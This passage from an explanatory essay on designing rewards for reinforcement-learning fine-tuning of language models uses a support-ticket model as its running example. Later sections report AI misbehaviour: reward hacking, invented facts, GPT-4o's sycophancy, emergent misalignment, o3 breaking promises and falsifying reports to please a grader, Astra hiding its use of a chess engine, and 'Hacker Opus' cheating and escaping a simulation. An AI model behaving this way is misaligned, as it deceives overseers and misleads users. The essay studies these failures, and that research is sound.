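| Gradual shift | 1, rising to 3 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes hurt and gradual ones help, but the table only weakly supports this. The gradual shift beat fixed weights for two of the three models, its average across all three was one point higher, and each setting has only one score. The gradual schedule also ends with far more weight on format than the abrupt one, so the two differ in more than smoothness.

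GRPO's normalisation is another reason for doubt. Once every response in a group has the right format, only the correctness reward varies, and normalisation cancels its weight when computing the advantages. A switch after the model has mostly learned the format should therefore have little effect, however sudden it is.

The 1.5-billion-parameter results fit this. On one main category of calls, the model with the abrupt switch scored 78.0%, the same as with fixed weights. It lost the most on declining to use irrelevant tools, where it scored 10.6% instead of 56.4%. The model with a lower weight on correctness throughout training did almost as badly, at 16.4%.

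Scheduling also didn't make an unhelpful reward component useful. Adding a reward for reasoning up to 512 tokens long lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 46.2% to 33.2%. Letting the target grow to 1,024 tokens during training lowered accuracy further, to 28.5%.

### The sequence of rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 combines supervised fine-tuning with rewards that join at different times. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report scores for each intermediate model. R1-Zero was a separate run from the base model, and the other four rows form the R1 pipeline:

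| Model | Latest training | Rewards | AIME 2024 | Instruction following | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning, 10,400 steps | Accuracy and format | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Supervised, thousands of examples | None | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Accuracy, format and language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Supervised, about 800,000 examples | None | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
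| R1 | Reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps | The same, plus preferences in the last 400 steps | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The first supervised stage addressed this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, describes how the team sampled R1-Zero's solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and had another model polish them, with people checking the results. The model trained on these examples, Dev1, followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small number of examples.

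The next stage recovered most of that loss with rule-based rewards. It also added a language reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. The team kept this reward even though it slightly lowered performance, because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The team found that training for more steps with the preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking, so it used that reward in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Mathematics, coding and logic problems kept their rule-based rewards. Scores on AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of general responses, rose by 25 points in this stage, while AIME scores rose by less than two.

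Some of the final gain may reflect the choice of tests. The helpfulness reward model was trained on judgements that another model made using Arena-Hard's prompt format, and R1 gained 17 points on that benchmark in the same stage. The published scores also compare successive stages, so they can't show how a single run with every reward from the start would have done.

### Length penalties that arrive late

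Developers also often delay the penalty for long responses. Applying it to every response from the first step can reduce accuracy. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model earned 1 for a right answer and lost 0.005 for each token. By step 50, its average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

The reward itself explains the result, because it rose even though the model got worse. At those averages, the reward was 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 before training and 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 afterwards, since the penalty fell by more than the first term. Introducing the same penalty later would only have postponed this outcome.

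The evidence for delaying a length penalty is mixed. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that early in training, shorter responses to a problem were more likely to be correct than longer ones, so a penalty initially pushed training in a helpful direction. This correlation weakened as training continued. Larger penalties also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) applies a length penalty to a problem only when all eight of the model's responses are correct, so the penalty doesn't need a single starting point for the whole run. Responses up to the median length lose nothing, the longest loses 1, and those in between lose a proportional amount. If the median is 4,000 tokens and the longest response has 6,000, a correct response of 5,000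 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correctness reward alone would give no signal in such a group, so the penalty doesn't compete with it.

They started from MiMo-7B-RL, which had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and used these mastered problems for 10% of each batch:

| Step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
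| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

Responses could be shortened by about a fifth with almost no loss of accuracy, but further shortening reduced accuracy more. The researchers recommend stopping when accuracy begins a sustained decline. The training used only mathematics problems, but responses to coding problems also became 32% shorter. Coding accuracy rose by 3.7 points because more programs fitted within the length limit.

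### A three-stage schedule for the ticket model

For the support tickets, let F and C again stand for valid JSON and right content, and let Q be a judge's score for the summary between 0 and 1. The company tests the model on 500 held-out emails every 20 steps:

| Stage | Reward | Condition for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format | F | At least 95% valid JSON in two tests in a row, with content still at least 35% right |
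| 2. Content | F × C | Two tests in a row fail to raise the share of usable tickets by 2 points over its best value |
| 3. Quality | F × C × (1 + 0.2Q) | Support agents no longer prefer the newer summaries, or the share of usable tickets falls 2 points below its best value |

The first stage needs the content condition because a model could get full reward by writing the same valid ticket for every email. The 35% threshold is a little over two standard errors below the starting content accuracy of 40%, measured on 500 emails. If the model leaves this stage with 95% valid JSON and 40% correct content, 38% of its tickets are usable. Only about 2% of groups of eight then give no learning signal under F × C, compared with 85% if training had started with F × C.

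Once 90% of tickets are usable, 43% of groups contain eight successes and give no signal. Adding the summary score makes most of those groups useful again. Its weight is only 0.2 because a larger weight would let better summaries make up for a larger fall in usable tickets. With a weight of 1, raising the average summary score from 0.5 to 0.9 would offset a fall in usable tickets from 90% to 71%, because 0.90 × 1.5 ≈ 0.71 × 1.9. With a weight of 0.2, the same improvement would offset a fall only to 84%. The gate limits this trade but doesn't prevent it, so the company still has to monitor the share of usable tickets.

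A few hundred example tickets could replace the first stage. Verma prefers to add remedies as problems appear. He starts with supervised fine-tuning, adds partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and gates the reward if the model exploits parts of it.

### Does the order matter?

The final reward determines which policy is best. Earlier stages can only affect how quickly training approaches that policy and whether it gets stuck before reaching it. For a model that can already solve some of the tasks, the order of training seems to have little effect.

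Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested whether the order of training problems matters. They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, then tested them on harder problems than any in training. They compared five ways of scheduling difficulty with the same number of updates and found no consistent advantage over random order. On word problems with 11 or more steps, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3% before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard. The study measured final accuracy, so a curriculum could still save training time.

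An advantage of random order is that easy problems stay available throughout training. The successful mix in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment was also unordered. Sahoo's two mixed schedules both reached 33% accuracy, whichever reward came first. The small gain from Li, Chen and Lu's curriculum is the best evidence here for order, and it disappeared when the problems became too hard.

The order of rewards matters more when one of them is safe only for a limited time. DeepSeek's preference reward could improve general responses for 400 steps, but the team had reason to expect reward hacking if training on it continued. If the team had used that reward first, the model could also have lost those gains over the many steps that followed.

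### Which habits last

After the reward for a behavior is removed, the behavior should persist if the new reward still depends on it, fade if it lowers the new reward, and otherwise drift. In the ticket schedule, the model should keep producing valid JSON in the second stage because F × C is zero without it. If the second stage used a judge that also accepted prose, the model could drift away from JSON because the reward would no longer require it.

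Responses shortened by a length penalty soon grow longer again when training continues on accuracy alone. Li, Duo and colleagues trained MiMo-7B-RL with the penalty for 20 steps, which shortened its responses by 16%. After another 90 steps on accuracy alone, they were only 3% shorter than at the start. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model kept more of the effect at first, with a 21% reduction shrinking to 10% after 145 steps. After a second round of compression and 280 more steps on accuracy, its responses were also only 3% shorter than at the start. Accuracy ended about a point higher in both cases, but a company that wants short responses has to keep rewarding them or stop training while they are short.

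DeepSeek's team still saw mixed languages in the last stage of reinforcement learning, even after using a language reward and supervised examples filtered to remove language mixing. The team kept the language reward in that stage. Later training can also weaken skills learned earlier. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy training matched uniform mixing overall, and that each order favoured the problems that came last. Mixing in 20% of earlier data mainly helped with the earlier or easier problems.

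Habits learned by imitation can be harder to remove. Qian and colleagues trained some models on 400 supervised examples before GRPO. This raised the training reward in the 3-billion-parameter run they plotted, but all four models scored lower on the function-call benchmark than models that went straight to GRPO. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 39.3% with the examples and 58.4% without them, and its rate of correctly declining irrelevant tools was 14% rather than 77%. These models already had general instruction tuning and could make some valid calls, so they had less to gain from the examples than a model that always scores zero.

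### When a gate makes the schedule unnecessary

A well-gated fixed reward can move through stages without a schedule. Consider this reward for the tickets:

F + F × C + 0.2 × F × C × Q

At the start, only 2% of tickets earn anything beyond F, so most of the signal is about format. Once every ticket in a group is valid JSON, F is the same for all of them and cancels out, so their rewards differ mainly because of content. Once they all have the right category and urgency too, only the summary score can differ. Each email moves through these stages as the model's tickets for it improve, whereas a schedule moves all emails at once.

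For the tickets, the three-stage schedule therefore adds little. It starts with the same 66% of silent groups as the gated reward, and its format-only stage could also teach the model to ignore the email. Li, Duo and colleagues' length penalty is also gated, since it switches on separately for each problem the model has mastered. They compared it with ungated penalties, though, and none of these studies tests a schedule against a gated fixed reward on the same task.

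A gated reward still needs some early successes, so a ticket model that wrote no valid JSON would first need example tickets or an easier task. Once most tickets are correct, the summary score supplies much of the remaining signal. The gate doesn't limit how long the model trains against a flawed judge, so the company still needs a rule for when to stop.

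## Is the reward the product specification?

Whoever writes the ticket model's reward decides which tickets training will make more common. It is a short step from there to the claim that the reward is the specification of the finished product. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. During this training, the designer's wishes reach the model only through the reward.
2. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores higher, provided the model can reach it.
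3. A requirement missing from the reward therefore has no protection, and the model pursues a wrongly stated requirement as stated.
4. So whoever writes the reward writes the specification of the product.

### An order number the customer never gave

Suppose a customer writes that they paid the March invoice twice but gives no order number, and the model produces this ticket:

```
{"category": "billing",
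 "urgency": "high",
 "summary": "Customer paid the March invoice for order 48213 twice and wants one payment back."}
```

The model made up the order number, 48213. The ticket still gets full marks for format and content because the JSON is valid and the category and urgency are right. The reward has no penalty for making up the number, but a support agent who looks it up will find either nothing or another customer's order.

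The summary score can make this worse. The last stage of the ticket schedule used the reward F × C × (1 + 0.2Q), where Q is the judge's score for the summary. Suppose F × C is 1 for all eight tickets for this email, but two have summaries that are more specific because they include a made-up number. If the judge gives those two summaries 0.9 and the other six 0.7, the rewards are 1.18 and 1.14. GRPO's normalisation turns this difference of 0.04 into an advantage of +1.73 for the two tickets with the made-up number and −0.58 for the other six.

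Once somebody thinks of the problem, the company could add a check for facts that don't appear in the email. But the reward still wouldn't penalize the model for copying a customer's card number into the summary.

### Habits that rise with the score

Even a judge that ignores order numbers doesn't keep their frequency constant. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe what happens to such a trait with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s be 1 if a ticket has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the ticket's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then:

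change in the trait's share = average of (ω × s) − average of s

If 10% of tickets contain a made-up number and an update makes those tickets 1.2 times as likely on average, the change is 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.10 = 0.02, so the share rises to 12%. The calculation is the same whatever made those tickets more likely. For example, the model might tend to write order numbers when it has correctly recognised a billing problem. If no ticket has the trait, both terms are zero and the trait can't spread. As the researchers point out, the equation only accounts for changes and can't forecast a whole run.

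They tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on it. The example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess.

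Wrong answers received no reward in any of these runs. But copying a suggestion that is right 90% of the time yields an average reward of 0.9, which may be more than such a small model could get by doing the arithmetic. The reward function was the same across runs, and whether the model learned to copy depended on the training prompts.

### What else reaches the model

The designer's choices can therefore reach the model outside the reward, through both the prompts and the starting model. Random rewards raised the accuracy of some Qwen models, so whatever those models learned can't have come from information in the reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate how a language model's initial habits shape what reinforcement learning strengthens, including a "rich-get-richer" effect.

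The drift penalty matters too. If the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, a standard result gives the best possible policy:

final probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose 10% of the starting model's tickets contain a made-up number, and these earn the extra 0.04 from the judge. The best policy makes up numbers in 14% of tickets with β = 0.1, in 23% with β = 0.04, and in all of them without the penalty. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The penalty thus restrains weak, accidental preferences far more than strong ones. These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would widen the reward gap.

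The company can also write "never state facts that aren't in the email" in the model's prompt. The model may well obey, because earlier training taught it to follow instructions. But if the reward still favours made-up numbers, training on it makes the model less likely to obey that instruction. So designers can shape the model's behaviour through prompts and earlier training as well as through the reward, but the reward can undo the effects of both.

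### When an omission is costly

Omitting something from a reward function does the most harm when it competes with what the function includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world on behalf of a person who values L attributes of the world but can include only J < L of them in the robot's objective. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

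Their first result is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the robot has settled on a state in which an omitted attribute is above its minimum. It could lower that attribute a little, use the resources this frees to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so the state wasn't final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but rewards only the first two, which are easier to measure. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with little revenue or engagement and plenty of the rest:

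| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete reward improves the system at first. A designer who checked it partway would find it much better and might leave it running until it was worse than at the start.

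The main theorem says that the loss can be unlimited. For any fixed, incomplete objective, optimisation eventually leaves the person below any level of utility one cares to name. This requires several assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of the resource.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which typically happens when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or increasing costs.
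- An omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table the damage stops at 14.1 because nothing falls below zero.
- The robot optimises the same objective to the limit.

A ticket summary fits the first part of this description fairly well. It has at most 20 words, so if the rubric rewards mentioning the invoice and the urgency, those mentions displace the account of what happened. Accuracy also competes with specific detail when an email contains few details to report. But a summary can be no worse than useless or misleading, and training stops after a limited number of steps. The theorem describes where unlimited optimisation leads, so it can't be used to predict how bad the company's tickets will be at step 300.

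Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. If the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, every gain in the rewarded total is a real gain. The drift penalty is a crude version of this, since it discourages all changes, including the ones the designer wants. The other remedy is to keep revising the objective so that it always rewards the attributes where improvement matters most. In the table, those attributes are revenue and engagement until all four values reach 5, at which point the designer should stop. This second remedy works if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the designer to keep up.

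### When a proxy can't mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask the stricter question of whether increasing a policy's proxy reward can ever decrease its true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If it rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preferences, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

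But a language model samples its responses at random, and the guarantee no longer holds for a robot that can also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else earns 0.6 from the proxy and is worth 0.6 to its owner. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns only 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every random policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only when it gives all policies the same score or ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

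This is because a policy's expected reward is the average of the rewards for what it might do, weighted by probability, so it rises fastest when the probabilities change in one fixed direction. Unless that direction is the same for the proxy and the true reward, some small change in the probabilities raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

Suppose one policy writes 91% of tickets with valid JSON and the required content, but a fifth of those include a made-up order number. Another policy writes 90% correctly and makes nothing up. A reward for format and content gives the first policy a higher score, 0.91 to 0.90, even though only 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of its tickets are good.

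This proves that a bad step exists, but training may never take it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts excellent policies that the proxy underrates and that training would never find. The result also depends on which policies are possible. If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. A language model's weights can produce only a small subset of all conceivable policies, but that subset is still infinite, and for infinite sets such a proxy may or may not exist.

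*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on what the base policy does, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. A ticket model that went from 2% to 73% good tickets would not count as hacking under this definition, though the company would still want to know about the made-up numbers.

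Skalse and colleagues recommend that developers treat learned rewards as a way to produce a policy under controlled conditions, and validate that policy before deploying it. This counts against calling the reward a specification at all, because validation only makes sense if there is some standard other than the reward.

### Rewarding the means

Wrongly stated requirements often reward a means as if it were the end. In a 2016 case, an agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded for collecting power-ups, which presumably seemed reasonable for a race, but it went round in circles collecting them instead of following the course.

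Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) that even a small reward for a means to a goal can lead an agent to stop pursuing the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 but takes about 1,000 steps each time, for an average of 0.1 per step. If each step spent at a halfway point earns 1, an agent that stays there forever earns ten times as much per step. A ticket is scored only once, at the end, so the model can't collect a small reward indefinitely. An agent that takes many actions may be able to, unless the reward is capped.

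### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its training combines many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the signals and their weights shape the model's behavior.

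The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

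Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two and the primary signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer gets the higher reward once the thumbs signal's weight exceeds 0.6. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no runs that add the changes one at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown.

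The checks before release missed the problem:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The user trial was a weak check on this reward because the trial's own measures included thumbs ratings. If people give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do so in the trial too. The testers' unease was the only result based on a different standard, and OpenAI released the model despite it.

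OpenAI's first fix was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's model receives, late on the Sunday after release. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to refine its training techniques. Most of the changes in its longer account concern testing. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to the release process, committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and planned to give hands-on testing more weight.

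At the time, OpenAI's written guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had balanced the reward wrongly, and the model's behaviour followed the reward.

### A style reward that spread

A specification can limit a requirement to certain situations, but applying a reward only in those situations doesn't guarantee that the learned behaviour will stay within them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal that encouraged its playful style also favoured metaphors about creatures. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, the signal tended to score those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

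The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward never applied, as in responses with it. OpenAI also suspects a feedback loop, because its supervised fine-tuning data included text from earlier models and contained many of these words.

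OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then and kept the goblin habit, so the company added an instruction against it to the prompt of its coding tool. Nobody at OpenAI had written a document asking for goblins. The people who wrote the reward shaped the product without knowing what they were specifying or where it would apply.

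### A cause of behaviour or a goal

The phrase "pursues a wrongly stated requirement as stated" suggests that the model's goal is the reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training doesn't necessarily produce this goal. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, use reward to strengthen the computations that led to an action. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of recognising, picking up and binning rubbish. Reward need not become the robot's goal, just as a person can enjoy pizza without caring about the signals in their brain.

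Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, an agent that heads for red things scores just as well as one that heads for the goal. Likewise, a ticket model that only looks for the word "invoice" could earn full reward in training, just like one that understands billing.

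This is a serious objection to treating the reward as a complete specification, but it doesn't refute the argument about omissions, because the made-up order number becomes more common in the model's outputs whether or not the model has goals.

Others dispute Turner's more general claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for many reinforcement learning algorithms. *Physics of RL* (2026) suggests, from a toy model, that more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to dominate, presumably because it is useful in every task. Turner later conceded that language models learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers models that optimise reward for its own sake more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary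 training won't produce them. He distinguishes this from specification gaming, such as writing code that returns the expected test outputs, which he agrees is common.

The best evidence on the question comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents that stated the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

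| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader made a difference of 78 points in the late version, up from 16 earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reward only builds habits. It doesn't refute Turner's prediction, which concerns models that interfere with the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish wanting the grader's approval from using it for some other end. But the result complicates a designer's task, because such a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, which may differ from the written reward function.

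### What words can state

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's written guidelines for its models, which contain hard rules that nobody using the model can override, defaults that people can change, and worked examples of difficult cases. By default, the model shouldn't be abusive, but it generally should roast a user who asks for it. A hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, whatever the user says. The Model Spec also gives reasons, which are meant to help with cases that no rule covers.

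A single score for a finished response contains none of this. But a judge can read the written rules and score a response against them, so the reward can in principle reflect any exception the judge understands. The rules shape training only to the extent that the judge applies them correctly.

OpenAI describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation" and acknowledges that its models don't fully follow it. It explains that training can lag behind a revision, can accidentally teach something contrary to the document, and can't cover every situation. A model can also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

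The revision of October 29, 2026 moved further from what a simple check could score. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision is based on faithfulness to human intent, which requires more than following instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of the model helping someone compare job offers. The model may consider that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided that it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach these principles.

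Written specifications also have gaps. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when the principles conflict.

The wording of a task affects whether a behaviour counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a strong program and only a win scores. The prompt described the test as a measure of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang argued that tools could reasonably count as part of the ability of a model trained to use them. When the prompt used "own reasoning" instead, Astra used the engine in one of 10 games and lost the other nine.

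That is a large effect for a small change, and it held in fresh games after Hoang had tried 41 wordings. It suggests that Astra will accept a clear restriction even if it loses as a result. Under the original wording, however, it always chose the reading that could win. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that people need to know beforehand that a model will do what they mean, and can't try every phrasing until one works. The made-up order number raises the same issue. If the company never told the model to stick to the email, it might call the result a gap in the instructions rather than hacking, but that wouldn't help its support agents.

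### The claim that survives

The reward is only part of the product specification. The starting model, the training prompts, the examples and the drift penalty also shape the product, and models that earn the same reward can behave differently on new emails. But among the behaviours a model already shows on its training prompts, the reward largely decides which ones reinforcement learning makes more common, even when the company has written down that it wants something else.

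The reward is therefore the part of the specification that this training enforces. The company should still keep a written list of everything it wants from a ticket, including that every fact must come from the email, and check which part of the reward would fall if the model ignored each item. If no part would fall, the requirement depends on behavior the model already had, which training may erode. The company can also test the finished model against the list, as long as the tests don't simply reuse the judge that supplied the reward.

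## What models learn from a flawed reward, and how flaws are found

The company could probably train the model to stop making up order numbers by correcting the reward. But a model rewarded for inventing details might also start inventing them in other kinds of writing, or learn more generally to aim for whatever its grader will accept. Several recent studies find that reward hacking spreads beyond the behavior originally rewarded, though their results differ on how far.

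### From cheating on code to other misconduct

In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became harmful in general. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it advised a bored user to try expired medicines, and its ideas for making money all involved theft or violence. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* showed that reward hacking, which arises by accident, can have an effect similar to that of the insecure code Evans's team chose on purpose. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic took a model from pretraining through to reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own training environments. Models that discovered how to earn the reward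 without doing the task then also misbehaved on unrelated tasks.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for the effect outside Anthropic's environments and partly reproduced it, which makes it less likely that the result came from a peculiarity of one company's training.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that hacking might spread this way because, when a grader rewards something the developer didn't want, training directly discourages the model from doing what the developer wants. The model may then learn to pursue the grader's approval as a separate target.

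### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

One remedy changes the training prompt instead of the reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompt. For example, if the training data contains solutions that cheat on tests, the prompt asks the model to hard-code the solution so that the tests pass. They then use the trained model without that instruction. In four supervised fine-tuning settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour.

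This is probably partly because the model has less to learn. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model starts a cheating solution with probability 0.05 when nobody asks for one and 0.90 when the prompt requests it. The push is then proportional to 0.95 without the request and 0.10 with it. The request also changes what the example teaches, because a model that cheats when asked is following instructions.

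Anthropic's study applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable prevented the hacking from leading to wider misconduct. Højmark and colleagues consider this protection partial, citing later evidence that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

For the tickets, the company could add "include a plausible order number even if the customer gives none" to the training prompts and delete the line before launch. But if it knows about this flaw, it would do better to fix the reward. A broader permission, such as "do whatever gets the ticket a high score", makes more sense when a developer suspects flaws and can't find them all. Neither instruction stops the model from being rewarded for bad tickets during training.

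### Misconduct when a task looks graded

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a narrower effect. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including ones with malformed tasks. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on benchmarks. It also hacked its way out of a simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

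On tasks without hacking, benchmarks or grading, however, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. The researchers could get it to do these things only by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

This boundary has several possible explanations. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may see cheating a grader as something done for a good cause, much as Evans's model could write insecure code for a cybersecurity class without turning harmful. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suggests that reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, while multi-step plans to cheat don't, because they only make sense where there is a score to gain. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, thinks the type of grader matters.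 A model can hack an automatic check but can only flatter a grader that uses looser criteria, and it may treat human users as the second type.

Nostalgebraist's distinction fits the goblin case, in which a verbal habit spread to responses where the reward never applied. It would also classify the made-up order number as a reflex, so the company should expect to see it in live emails. The evidence for the other half of the theory is weaker, since it rests partly on Nostalgebraist's own daily use of two models.

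Much ordinary work looks like a graded task, so the boundary offers little reassurance. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to make a failing test pass has given it a task, a checker and a visible definition of success.

### What the model believes about its grader

The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues measured this dependence on the grader directly. When the late version believed that the grader rewards completion, it broke its promise about as often as it had before the researchers taught it anything about the grader. This means that before the teaching, it was already behaving roughly as if only completing the task counted. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the late version was again much more sensitive than the early one to what the grader rewards.

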